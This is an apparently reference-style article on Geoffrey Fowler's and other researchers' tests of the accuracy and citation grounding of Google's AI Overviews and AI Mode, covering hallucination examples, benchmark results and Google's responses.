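# Geoffrey A. Fowler on errors in Google's AI Overviews and AI search answers

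## Fowler and Google's AI search answers

Geoffrey A. Fowler is a technology journalist who tests consumer products and reports on whether they work for the people who use them. Since 2024 he has tested the answers that artificial intelligence (AI) writes in response to web searches, chiefly those Google places above its list of links. He did this in 2024 and 2025 as technology columnist of The Washington Post, and in 2026 with a nonprofit institute that tests AI products for children. Google's answers reach more than two billion people a month. Some of the answers are wrong but usually look no different from correct ones.

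### Fowler's career and method

Fowler joined The Wall Street Journal in September 2001 and stayed for 16 years. He reported from Hong Kong and China, moved to San Francisco in 2009 to cover the technology industry, and became a personal-technology columnist in 2014. His Washington Post column ran from October 2017 until the newspaper laid him off on 4 February 2026, as Roush reported in *Washington Post tech columnist Fowler among the layoffs* (2026). Fowler wrote in his Substack essay *The truth about covering tech at Bezos’s Washington Post* that most of the Post's technology reporters and more than 300 other journalists lost their jobs in the same round.

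In that essay he described his approach as finding out how technology works, or fails to work, "by experimenting with it myself". His colleague Chris Velazco coined his motto, "We the users". He judges a product by what it does for the person using it and has little interest in which company is ahead. Harvard Magazine's 2019 profile, *Technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler*, connects this habit to his anthropology degree and describes several of his experiments. When Apple advertised that what happens on an iPhone stays there, Fowler asked a former National Security Agency employee to examine the traffic leaving his phone, and found 5,400 data trackers in a week. He went through four years of recordings his Amazon Echo speaker had kept of him. After Apple told him it could not repair his dying AirPods, he cut them open with dental tools.

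For AI search, the same method means typing in questions and checking the answers. This works well for exposing failures that a company has overlooked or played down, but less well for showing how common they are, because one person can check only so many answers. Fowler acknowledged this limit in *What is AI doing to our kids?*, the post announcing his next job, where he looked forward to being more than "one columnist with a Best Buy receipt and 1,400 words".

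That job is at the Youth AI Safety Institute, which opened on 5 May 2026 as part of Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. The institute has an annual budget of $20 million. Fowler is its Head of Public Engagement, a role he likens to an editor-at-large. He works alongside its researchers and clinicians and makes their findings usable for families and lawmakers. AI search was among the institute's first subjects. In July 2026, Fowler's *Google’s AI Search is failing kids* (2026) reported the results of more than 2,600 searches from accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. The institute gave Google Search its lowest rating, "Unacceptable Risk".

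According to its launch announcement (Common Sense Media, 2026), the institute's funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, and the institute alone controls its standards and published results. Gruber (2026), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, praised Fowler's record as a reviewer but was skeptical about "the foxes funding the henhouse inspectors". The funding is a particular concern for work on Google, because Anthropic and OpenAI compete with it. However, Common Sense Media had already published critical assessments of both companies' chatbots, and its Google report includes many of the searches it used, so anyone can try them.

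### From a test version to the default

Google announced the Search Generative Experience (SGE), the test version of its AI search answers, in May 2023. A year later it renamed the feature AI Overviews and launched it in the United States at I/O, its annual developer conference. Since then, AI-written summaries have appeared above many ordinary search results without users asking for them. Several wrong answers spread widely online, and within weeks of the launch Google responded with a long defense, covered in 9to5Google's *Google explains AI Overviews’ viral mistakes and updates, defends accuracy*.

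AI Mode, which followed in 2025, is a separate, chatbot-style search that researches a question on the web, answers at length and takes follow-up questions. According to PPC Land, a trade publication on search marketing, Google first offered it in March as an experiment for paying subscribers, opened it to all American users on 20 May, and extended it to over 40 more countries in October.

In May 2026 Google redesigned its search box for the first time in 25 years. The new box expands to fit longer questions and suggests how to phrase them. Nick Fox, the executive who oversaw the change, told Smith (2026), in *Google's Nick Fox on remaking its search engine*, that people "don't want incorrect information" and that a reputation for accuracy had served the company well. Google also made a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, the default across Search that month, so tests from 2024 or 2025 covered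 software that Google has since replaced.

AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026 and AI Mode more than 1 billion, according to Google's chief executive (Pichai, in *I/O 2026* (2026)). The AI Overviews figure mostly reflects exposure, since the overviews appear whether or not users want them. In October 2026 Google credited its AI features with the fastest growth in search queries in five years (Kanchwala, in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*).

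### How Google produces an AI Overview

Suppose someone types "can I take my dog on the Sunday ferry to Pellan Island". The island and the ferry are fictional. The ferry company's current web page allows dogs on weekday boats and bars them on Sundays, so the right answer is no.

Google's software first determines whether to show an AI Overview. For some searches, particularly sensitive ones, the user gets only links. For the rest, the software looks for relevant pages in Google's index, its stored record of the web. For the ferry question, it might find the company's own page, two travel blogs, a forum thread and a humor site run by islanders.

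A language model then writes the answer. This is a program that has learned from a vast quantity of text which words tend to follow which, and that uses those patterns to produce new text. Here it draws on the pages the search has just fetched as well as on its training, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Google's May 2024 post *AI Overviews* stresses that the model differs from an ordinary chatbot because it is tied into the ranking systems Google has long used to find relevant, high-quality pages. Google adds in a later explainer that the model is a customized version of Gemini, its main family of AI models, and that it also works with the Knowledge Graph, a Google database of facts about people, places and things.

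Finally the page displays the finished text, perhaps three sentences about dogs and ferries, with links to some of the sources. A reader is likely to treat each link as a footnote and assume that the linked page supports the sentence beside it. Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, the full report behind the July 2026 rating, explains why a linked page may not contain what the answer attributes to it. The links generally do lead to pages that the system consulted, but the model has compressed and paraphrased several pages at once and may have mixed in material from its training.

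### Where errors enter

An error can start with a bad source. A passenger on the forum writes that the crew never checks and dogs are fine on any day. The search fetches the thread because it closely matches the question, and the model repeats the claim. When Common Sense Media audited more than 2,100 citations in Google's AI answers, 29% led to Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and other sites where anyone can post, all in the same format as links to medical institutions or peer-reviewed research. Citing many such sites does not prove that many answers are wrong. For some questions, such as whether a gadget breaks after a month, other customers are the best source. But the format does not help readers tell those questions from ones about medicine or law.

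An overview can also present a joke as fact. For example, the islanders' humor site might announce that dogs with a captain's license sail free on Sundays, and the overview might report only that dogs sail free on Sundays. Errors of this type drew much of the ridicule in May 2024. MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* reported that Liz Reid, Google's head of search, traced some of them to satire and nonsensical questions. A data void is a subject on which hardly any serious pages exist. Few people write seriously about absurd questions, so a joke may be the closest match the search can find.

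Outdated pages cause errors that are harder to notice. One of the travel blogs dates from 2019, when the ferry company still took dogs every day, and nothing in its wording shows that it is old. In the 2026 tests, both of Google's AI products sometimes sent users to the National Eating Disorders Association's helpline, which has been out of service since 2023. Google told the institute that it was fixing the problem.

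Even when the search finds the right page, the model can misread it. The ferry company lists its rules in a table with separate columns for weekdays and Sundays, and the overview takes its answer from the weekday column. When asked who was number one on the Billboard Artist 100, a ranking of musicians, AI Overviews named the artist with the top song on a different chart, the Hot 100. Better ranking of sources does little to prevent a mistake like this, because the search has already found the right page.

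Summarizing causes similar damage. Common Sense Media points out that summaries are most likely to keep statements that many sources repeat. If both travel blogs say that the ferry welcomes dogs and only the company's page mentions the Sunday exception, the summary may leave out that exception, which is the information the user needs.

Last, the model can make something up. The overview states that a dog needs a $5 ticket, although none of the pages mentions a fee. Researchers call this a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Questions that rest on a false assumption are especially likely to cause hallucinations. When the institute's testers asked what the Supreme Court had decided "last Thursday" about student data privacy, AI Overviews described a unanimous ruling that the court had not made, including a named defendant and legal holdings. Such inventions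 are hard to catch when the details around them are true.

An outside tester sees only the finished answer and its links, so they can often show that an answer is wrong but not why. The dead helpline number, for example, might have come from an old web page or from the model's training data. Repeating the search may not reveal which, because the answers vary. In the institute's history tests, 43% of repeated, identical queries returned materially different answers.

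Tests also differ in what they count as a good answer. An answer is grounded if its cited sources support what it says. An overview can be grounded but false if it accurately repeats the forum passenger's claim and links to the thread, or true but ungrounded if it correctly says the dog isn't allowed but links to a page about parking. Some tests check only whether the answer is right. SimpleQA, for example, is a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) of short factual questions with one accepted answer each, and a system can do well on it while citing poor sources.

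Links protect only readers who open them. In *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, a May 2026 episode of the public radio program On Point, the host asked AI Mode about Supreme Court rulings on voting rights and found that the only link attached to a set of arguments led to an Instagram page. Her guest, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain, said that something like 60% of searches are zero-click, meaning that the user opens no website outside the search engine. By that estimate, most searches end without the user checking a source on another site, though the figure does not measure how many of those users believed what they read.

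### AI Overviews and AI Mode

AI Overviews and AI Mode both use retrieval-augmented generation, and both can fail in all the ways described above. But they differ enough that a result for one is weak evidence about the other, and Fowler's results differ between them. AI Overviews appear without the user asking for them and treat each search separately. Users normally have to click to enter AI Mode, although attaching a photo or file to a search also opens it. AI Mode keeps track of the user's earlier questions, and its queries are about three times as long as conventional ones. Google offers no setting that turns either product off.

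An AI search answer can change completely when it takes earlier searches into account. One of the institute's testers searched for extreme weight-loss tips and then asked about a strange red mark on the knuckles. AI Overviews listed contact dermatitis and eczema. AI Mode connected the mark with the earlier searches, identified it as a possible sign of habitual purging and urged emergency care. AI Mode was also better at rejecting questions built on a false assumption, doing so about 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for AI Overviews. But both scored poorly on a test of social bias, and AI Mode scored lower.

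The boundary between AI Overviews and AI Mode has become less visible since May 2026, when Google added an "Ask Anything" box to the bottom of every AI Overview. Typing a follow-up question there takes the user into AI Mode. By July, Google's chief executive was calling the pair "one seamless Search experience" (Pichai, in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026)). Someone who reads an overview and asks one more question may have used both products without noticing.

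## What Fowler tested and what he found

Fowler's two main tests of AI search covered different products. In April 2024 he reviewed SGE, which Google renamed AI Overviews the following month, and judged its answers worse than the old Google's. In August 2025 he had librarians score nine free AI tools, and Google's AI Mode scored highest. The details below come from independent accounts of the two columns, not the columns themselves.

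### The April 2024 column

The Washington Post published the first column, *I tried the new Google. Its answers are worse*, on 1 April 2024. Fowler (2024) wrote that Google had "supercharged" its search engine with AI and added, "Somehow, that also made it dumber." According to Columbia Journalism Review, SGE was still part of Search Labs, where Google lets users experiment with new features. Google was about to move it into the main search product, for the general public.

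The Washington Post's *Google’s AI-‘supercharged’ Search Generative Experience, or SGE, sometimes makes up facts* (2024), a news digest's entry for Fowler's column, lists both misread questions and made-up facts among SGE's faults. SFist, a San Francisco news site, recounted that when Fowler searched for the plot of *The Big Bang Theory*, a television comedy, SGE explained the origin of the universe. Three days after the Academy Awards ceremony, it described the Oscars as still to come and offered a list of nominees. According to SFist, the ordinary search results further down the page would have been more helpful. Fowler complained that Google had placed a poor answer above better ones it already had.

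His most revealing search was for Danny's Dan Dan Noodles, a San Francisco restaurant that does not exist. According to SGE, it could have "long lines and crazy wait times" and had a two-year waitlist with 4,000 people on it. In Tynan Files' *Google’s AI search engine is batsh\*t crazy*, Dan Tynan traced these details to their sources. The waitlist was real but belonged to another business, Laowai Noodles, which the San Francisco Chronicle had written about. The phrase about wait times came from a Yelp review of a different restaurant that serves dan dan noodles. A reader who checked the links would have found the waitlist on a reputable newspaper's site, and would have caught the error only by noticing that the article was about a different business.

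The question was a bit of a trick, since few people search for imaginary restaurants, but people do misremember names. A useful search engine would tell them it couldn't find the place. Tynan repeated the search in May, got no AI summary, and wondered whether the column had "touched a nerve" at Google. If so, the example was no longer a good test, because Google could suppress its AI answer to one query without fixing the fault that produced it.

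SFist's own searches that month suggest the renamed product still had such faults. AI Overviews placed the first inaugural ball at "Dolley Madison's hotel" in Washington, but the ball was at Long's Hotel, and Madison was a co-host. When SFist searched again 24 hours later, the answer named the right hotel.

Fowler showed that an ordinary user could get SGE to fail in several ways, including on a subject as prominent as the Oscars. His examples do not establish an error rate, because the accounts of the column describe striking failures but do not give the total number of searches. Google's Liz Reid told the Post that hallucinations were very infrequent, and a handful of examples could not prove her wrong.

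The most famous mistakes came later, and people other than Fowler found them. In late May 2024, social media users shared an AI Overview that recommended mixing glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. Advice to eat rocks circulated around the same time. Fortune (2024) traced the glue advice to what seemed to be an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. It also described an answer in which Andrew Jackson, who died in 1845, graduated from the University of Wisconsin in 2005. The glue answer had a different cause from the invented restaurant. Google's software had copied one bad page almost word for word, a mistake that better source selection could prevent. In the restaurant answer, it had combined accurate pages into a false statement, so more reputable sources would not have been enough.

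### The August 2025 librarian test

By 2025 Fowler had moved from collecting examples of AI failures to scoring AI tools. Less than three months before the librarian test, he published a reading test of five chatbots, which Erickson summarized in *Which AI Bot Reads Best?* Each chatbot answered 115 questions about a novel, medical research, legal contracts and political speeches, and experts commented on the results. None scored above 70%. Anthropic's Claude came first and was the only one that never hallucinated.

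In that test the chatbots were given the documents. A search tool must also find the right ones, so Fowler turned to librarians for help testing that. The column appeared on 27 August 2025. It quoted Trevor Watkins of George Mason University, according to the university's *We tested which AI gave the best answers without making stuff up* (2025). In a later piece for The Washington Post, Fowler described the goal as "finding which AI could save us time, while also not giving wrong answers". He added that many public libraries and universities now have "AI librarians", like the ones who helped him, to help people use the technology for research.

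The fullest independent account is Asia Business Daily's *The Most Accurate Free AI Revealed... ChatGPT Ranks Second, Who Is No.1?*. The testers put 30 difficult questions to nine tools, using the free versions available in July and August. The tools were Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews; ChatGPT running OpenAI's new GPT-5 model; ChatGPT running the older GPT-4 Turbo; Claude; Meta AI; Microsoft's Bing Copilot; the AI search engine Perplexity; and Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The testers left out the newer Grok 4 because it had no free version.

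| Place | Tool | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google AI Mode | 60.2 |
| 2 | ChatGPT with GPT-5 | 55.1 |
| 3 | Perplexity | 51.3 |
| 4 to 7, order unknown | AI Overviews, Bing Copilot, ChatGPT with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude | between 40.1 and 51.3 |
| 8 | Grok 3 | 40.1 |
| 9 | Meta AI | 33.7 |

The questions fell into five categories: quiz facts, specialist sources, recent events, built-in bias and images. AI Mode gave the most accurate answers on quiz facts and recent events. Bing Copilot was best at finding specialist sources, and Perplexity at interpreting images. GPT-4 Turbo gave the least biased answers and also outperformed the newer GPT-5 in some other respects. The overall winner was therefore not the best tool for every task.

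Okaz, a Saudi newspaper, gave some of the reasons for the scores. Copilot was good at reaching rare documents. Meta AI and Grok did badly on complex research questions and drew on unreliable material from social media. ChatGPT had some trouble keeping up with recent sources.

Google's AI Mode won Fowler's test, even though he had earlier called Google's AI answers worse than what they replaced. This is good evidence that he was not simply hostile to the company. It does not reverse his earlier verdict, because in 2024 he was criticizing a different product, the forerunner of AI Overviews.

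The independent accounts do not include a score for AI Overviews. The published top three and bottom two places imply that it must have finished between fourth and seventh, with a score from 40.1 to 51.3, which is between 9 and 20 points behind AI Mode. For most people, this result is more important than AI Mode's because they see AI Overviews by default.

Companies also ranked differently in the two 2025 tests. Claude won the reading test but finished no higher than fourth in the search test. Google's Gemini often struggled in the reading test, particularly on literature, but Google had the best tool in the search test. The tests used different questions and different versions of the software, so their results are only loosely comparable. The difference is still consistent with the idea that finding the right page and understanding it are separate skills, and Google has worked on finding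 pages for decades.

### Interpreting the scores

According to Asia Business Daily, the Post acknowledged that its test deliberately targeted the weaknesses of AI, so AI Mode's score of 60.2 does not mean that it gets four in ten everyday searches wrong. Hard questions help separate good tools from bad ones, because easy questions would have given all nine similar marks, but they also push every score below what a typical user would experience. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reported that in a later and much larger automated test, AI Overviews answered 85% and then 91% of a standard set of factual questions correctly. Those figures and the librarians' scores can both be right, because the tests used different questions and marking methods.

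The Post also concluded that AI still fails on a significant number of everyday questions. The test supports this only in part, because its questions were picked for difficulty. It can show that AI tools fail on questions a person might plausibly ask, but not how often they fail in daily use.

Thirty questions is also a small sample. If they all counted equally, each was worth about 3.3 points, and AI Mode led GPT-5 by one and a half questions. Chance alone can produce a gap of that size. If each answer is marked right or wrong, a tool that can fully answer 60% of all questions of this kind would score between 43 and 77 on about 19 in 20 random sets of 30. Partial credit would narrow that range, and giving every tool the same questions makes the comparison fairer, but the order near the top is still uncertain. The gap of about eight questions between AI Mode and Meta AI is much harder to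 attribute to chance. The evidence is weakest for the category winners, because five categories of equal size would have had only six questions each.

The figure of 900 answers makes the test sound bigger than it was. It comes from the Post's introduction to the column, quoted in mesazona's blog post *TECH REVIEW* (2025). Nine tools answering 30 questions produce 270 answers, and three judges scoring each answer produce 810 scores. None of the accounts explains the total of 900, though the discrepancy makes little difference to the result. Having three people score the same answer guards against one judge's mistakes or quirks, but it does not show how the tool would handle a new question.

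Testing only free versions suited Fowler's readers, most of whom could try the same tools at no cost. Including paid versions would not necessarily have helped the companies that sell them. Columbia Journalism Review compared how well eight AI search tools cited news articles and found that the paid chatbots gave more confidently incorrect answers than the free ones.

A more serious gap is that the nine tools did not include ordinary search results. In 2024 Fowler had claimed that Google's AI answers were worse than its regular ones, but the librarians' scores do not show whether that was still true, because they compare AI tools only with one another. Some experts have since come to prefer AI tools for certain tasks. Caulfield, a specialist in information literacy, said in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that he now starts with tools such as AI Mode,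 instead of a traditional search engine, to find new sources outside his own field.

### The case for testing by hand

Many reporters judge AI tools by trying them out informally, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Cynthia Tu, a data reporter at the nonprofit newsroom Sahan Journal, calls such trials "vibe checks". Fowler's 2024 column could be criticized as one too, because he chose the searches and judged the answers himself. In the 2025 test, every tool got the same set of questions and outside experts graded the answers, which addresses much of that criticism.

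The best argument for using human judges is that software would struggle to mark some of the categories. It can mark a benchmark such as SimpleQA by comparing each reply with the accepted answer. This works well for quiz facts but badly for questions about recent events, because the right answer may change between the writing of the test and the marking. For a question about specialist sources, the judge has to decide whether a document is the one a researcher needs, and for a question about bias there may be no single correct reply. People ask such questions all the time, but an automatic test can easily leave them out because they are awkward to mark.

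Expert judges can also notice that an answer is bad even though nothing in it is false. When Which?, the British consumer organization, ran its own test of AI tools, some of them pointed users to dubious paid services when free ones were available. A checker looking only for factual errors could have passed those answers. Experts can also give an answer credit for useful information that no answer key asks for. In the NPR test, researchers asked how many people had signed a petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president, and ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. A grader checking only the number would have missed that warning, which was the most valuable part of the reply.

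The Criminal Law Library Blog, which discussed Fowler's reading test, argued that librarians' training in research methods and information literacy qualifies them to audit AI systems for factual accuracy. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports that Google objected to the large automated test because one AI had graded another. Using human judges avoids that problem, but they have biases of their own. Librarians may value an authoritative source more highly than a shopper in a hurry would. The accounts of Fowler's test also do not report how often his three judges agreed.

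Larger studies also check sources systematically. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), for example, assessed both the quality of the sources and how faithfully the overviews reflected them. Human testing can also be scaled up. In a study by library staff in the NHS, Britain's health service, 13 volunteers evaluated AI Overviews and AI Mode using a structured script, which makes different testers' results easier to compare. Fowler's own work also expanded, from 30 questions for each tool to more than 2,600 searches a year later, in his new employer's July 2026 assessment.

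Running more searches would not be enough to establish an error rate for everyday use. The questions would also have to resemble what people type into Google, and Google holds the records of those searches. Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* describes the same obstacle in testing chatbots on elections, where outsiders cannot systematically measure the scale of the problem without access to the necessary data.

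## Google's defence and how often the answers are wrong

Google has defended its AI answers in much the same way since May 2024, saying that most are accurate and that the bad ones come from searches hardly anyone makes. Outside tests partly support this. In early 2026, AI Overviews correctly answered about nine in ten short factual questions. But the pages they cited often didn't support everything in the answers, and on health questions the answers left out much of what doctors thought they should include.

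### Google's case

Soon after the launch, people shared wrong answers about rattlesnake bites, the number of American presidents and Barack Obama's religion, according to Axios' *Google's AI summaries cause headaches and spawn memes*. Google told Axios that the examples came from "generally very uncommon queries" and that the vast majority of AI Overviews were high quality.

Google made its full argument in its May 2024 post. It said AI Overviews generally do not make things up as other language-model products might, because Google built them to show only information that top web results support. It said errors usually happen because the system misreads a question or the wording on a web page, or because there are too few good pages. Google said its tests found AI Overviews about as accurate as featured snippets, the boxed extracts from web pages that it already showed above its results,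 but it gave no figure for either. It also said that the links let people explore further, and that those who clicked were more likely to stay on the page they reached.

Google also said many of the screenshots were fake. Some appeared to show dangerous advice about depression, leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant, and Google said those overviews never existed. The advice to eat rocks was real, but practically no one had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshot spread. The answer came from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website.

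Google listed some of the more than a dozen technical changes it had made in response. It had:

- improved its detection of nonsensical searches, which should not produce an AI Overview
- limited the use of satire and humor
- limited the use of forum posts and other user-generated content that could give misleading advice
- restricted AI Overviews on searches where they had not proved helpful
- tightened the conditions for showing them on health searches.

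Google reported in the post that it found a violation of its content policies on fewer than one in seven million unique queries that produced an overview. Those policies cover harmful or obscene material, so the figure is not an error rate and would not include an overview with the wrong date for the Oscars.

The rare-query explanation fits the rocks and Fowler's imaginary restaurant. It fits less well with his Oscars search or questions about how many presidents there have been, which are sensible things to ask. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google AI ethics researcher, rejected the idea that critics were just collecting "gotchas". She argued that the odd answers pointed to foreseeable harm, such as a child's death.

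Google has responded to Fowler's work in similar terms since 2024, when Liz Reid said hallucinations were very infrequent. When Fowler's new employer rated Google Search an unacceptable risk for children in July 2026, Google disputed the report the same day, according to Bonggolto's *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (2026).

Later measurements suggest that some of the fixes worked. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026. Social media and other lightly moderated platforms made up 14% of the pages AI Overviews cited, but 50% of the links on the first page of ordinary results. Overviews were also rarer on political searches than on most others, which fits Google's stated caution about sensitive topics.

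The restrictions on health searches look much looser. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 for *Does the Citation Matter?*, and 96.4% produced an AI Overview. Their questions were long, with a median of 31 words, and longer searches trigger overviews more often. Even so, Google rarely withheld overviews on medical questions, including those where a poor answer could do the most damage.

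### The Oumi test

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to measure the accuracy of AI Overviews, and published the results in April 2026. Oumi used 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. According to the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times report, *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3.

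Webb (2026) gives Oumi's account of the procedure in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Software typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the overview and copied the passages it cited. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the overview with the accepted answer. An Oumi model, HallOumi++, checked whether the cited passages supported each claim.

Some of the errors came from poor sources. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987, a year too late. It cited a Facebook post with no opening date, a travel blog with an inexact one and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Google also made an error despite citing a good source. It linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but told the user there was no record of his induction.

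Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes". One objection was that SimpleQA's answer key contains mistakes. Google prefers its own version of the benchmark, which has fact-checked answers and about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that each Gemini model's scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points of each other. If the same holds for AI Overviews, mistakes in the key might change the 91% figure a little but would not change the overall finding.

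Google's complaint that one AI graded another is weak against the accuracy figures, because checking whether an overview contains a known date or name is easy for a modern model. The complaint is stronger against Oumi's findings about sources, which require a judgment on every claim. Oumi checked HallOumi's verdicts by hand on only 25 accurate overviews. Agnoli and colleagues used an earlier, public version of HallOumi and compared it with human coders on 100 statements. HallOumi and the coders disagreed on 19, and in 16 of those the coders found support that HallOumi had missed, so at least that version made Google look worse than it was.

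Google's best objection is that SimpleQA does not resemble what people search for. Its question writers had to find questions that made GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate, according to *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, so the test is harder than a random set of factual questions. But other features make it easier. Its questions have fixed, undisputed answers, which many real searches lack. A search engine can also look the answers up, while the benchmark's designers meant it for models without internet access, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

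Google could show which is larger, but it has not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data, as David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology complained. It said in 2024 that it had tested AI Overviews on samples of typical user queries before launch. Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, called Google's point about unrepresentative questions "somewhat valid" but said that outside evaluations were crucial because of the conflict of interest.

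On the whole, the accuracy figures favor Google. The share of wrong answers fell from 15% to 9% in four months, and Google has replaced the model again since. The figures also support Google's claim that connecting the model to search reduces errors. In Google's own testing, Gemini 3 without search was wrong 28% of the time, though the two tests may not be strictly comparable. A narrower version of Fowler's complaint still holds, because an error rate of 9% on questions with clear, findable answers is high for text that Google places above the pages containing those answers. The Times opened its report with a man who asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. Google told him there were no credible reports of the death, directly above a news headline about it.

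### Do the sources support the answers?

The Times reported that 37% of correct answers were "ungrounded" in October, meaning that the linked pages did not fully support them, and that the figure rose to 56% in February. Webb's account shows that these are shares of all the answers compared, including the wrong ones:

| Result for the same 158 questions | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
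|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

Among correct answers alone, the ungrounded share rose from about 42% to about 60%, so the Times slightly understated the problem. But the comparison covers only the 158 questions for which Oumi reliably obtained both an overview and its citations in both rounds. The increase is probably too large to be chance, though questions that happened to be easy to process may not represent the rest. The result was similar in a larger set of 1,609 questions, available only for Gemini 3, where 57% of correct answers in February had at least one unsupported claim.

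Oumi also applies the label "ungrounded" strictly. If an overview gave the right year for a museum's opening, cited a page that confirmed it, and added an unsourced remark about the gift shop, Oumi would count the whole overview as ungrounded, even though the user could easily verify the year they had asked about.

Counting individual claims gives a milder result, but the studies still differ widely. Oumi found that 33% of claims lacked support, while Xu and colleagues found 11%. Part of the gap is probably because Oumi compared claims only with the specific passages that Google's links highlighted, while Xu and colleagues used the full text of every cited page they could retrieve. Xu and colleagues could therefore find support that appeared elsewhere on a page.

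The two studies' results are much closer for whole overviews. Xu and colleagues found support for every claim in 42% of overviews, and Oumi found that 39% were both correct and fully supported. The overviews in the first study contained about 13 claims each, compared with three in Oumi's, so each had many more chances to include an unsupported claim. Most overviews can therefore contain at least one even when only 11% of claims are unsupported.

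Most of the unsupported claims that Xu and colleagues found were missing from the cited pages, but in 2.7% of all claims, a cited page contradicted the overview. The researchers could not read social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the 11% would fall to about 5%. Google told NPR that overviews sometimes draw on several pages and may involve extra searches related to the user's question. Drawing on several pages does not explain the unsupported claims, because the researchers checked each claim against all the readable pages the overview cited. The extra searches may explain where a claim came from, but readers cannot check a page without a link to it.

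For health questions, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the cited pages failed to support 43% of the statements they could check, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Of all statements, 21% were factual claims with no citation. Xu and colleagues had found that health was the best-supported subject, with 95% of claims backed up. But their health sample was only 74 overviews from trending searches, whereas Agnoli and colleagues used thousands of detailed questions of the kind a patient might ask a doctor.

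The evidence on source quality is more favourable to Google. Xu and colleagues found that the websites cited in AI Overviews were more credible on average than the first page of ordinary results as a whole, though slightly less credible than the top three links. Agnoli and colleagues likewise found a small advantage for the top five ordinary results. On this evidence, the sources used in Google's AI answers are of roughly the same quality as the top few links.

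Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's citations supported it and how accurate and complete it was. Overviews with no citations scored about the same as the rest. This weakens Google's argument that backing from web pages keeps the answers reliable. One possible explanation is that the model answers largely from its training and finds suitable links afterwards, but the study could not test that.

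### How many wrong answers an hour?

Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. The Times concluded that AI Overviews produce tens of millions of wrong answers every hour, and TechSpot put the figure at more than 57 million. That number applies a 10% error rate to every search, but many searches show no overview. The total depends heavily on how many do:

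| Share of searches with an AI Overview | Overviews an hour | Wrong answers an hour at a 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in TechSpot's figure | 571 million | 57 million |
| 18%, as Pew Research Center found in March 2025 | 103 million | 10 million |
| 13.7%, as Xu and colleagues found for trending searches in 2026 | 78 million | 8 million |

Neither of the lower shares is reliable today, because Pew's is old and sports made up half of the searches in the 2026 study. In that study, overviews appeared on 65% of searches phrased as questions, so the share will rise if people ask more questions. Overviews would have to appear on about 35% of all searches to produce even 20 million wrong answers an hour.

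The 10% error rate is no more certain, because it comes from the SimpleQA benchmark. If the true error rate on everyday searches were 1%, overviews on 18% of searches would still produce about a million wrong answers an hour. Google can fairly say that the headline number is unproven, but its usual defense, that errors are rare, is less reassuring for a product this large.

### Compared with ordinary search

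These figures don't measure whether people would have done better without the AI. Neither Fowler's librarians nor Oumi tested ordinary search results. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, compared AI with ordinary search in July 2026, but only on foreign propaganda. For each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. They put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines, and examined the AI summaries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo.

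The chatbots correctly debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left the stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries did so more often. This is the closest test yet of Fowler's 2024 claim that Google's AI answers were worse than its links, and it gives him some support. But the comparison pools the summaries from all three search engines, and Bing's did worst. Google's debunked the stories most of the time. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled, Google's overview rejected the premise.

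The marking was also generous to ordinary search. A results page passed if it had one relevant link that did not repeat the falsehood, even if a hurried reader might never open it. Google said that many of the answers marked as failures had offered useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare". It had said much the same two years earlier about the answers on rocks and pizza glue. The argument is weaker here, because people do ask about false stories that are circulating, and bad answers to those questions do more harm.

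In an earlier comparison, from February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. The researchers chose excerpts whose source appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, according to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, and Google's Gemini chatbot got one of 200 answers completely right. The study did not cover AI Overviews, and the companies have since replaced most of the models it tested.

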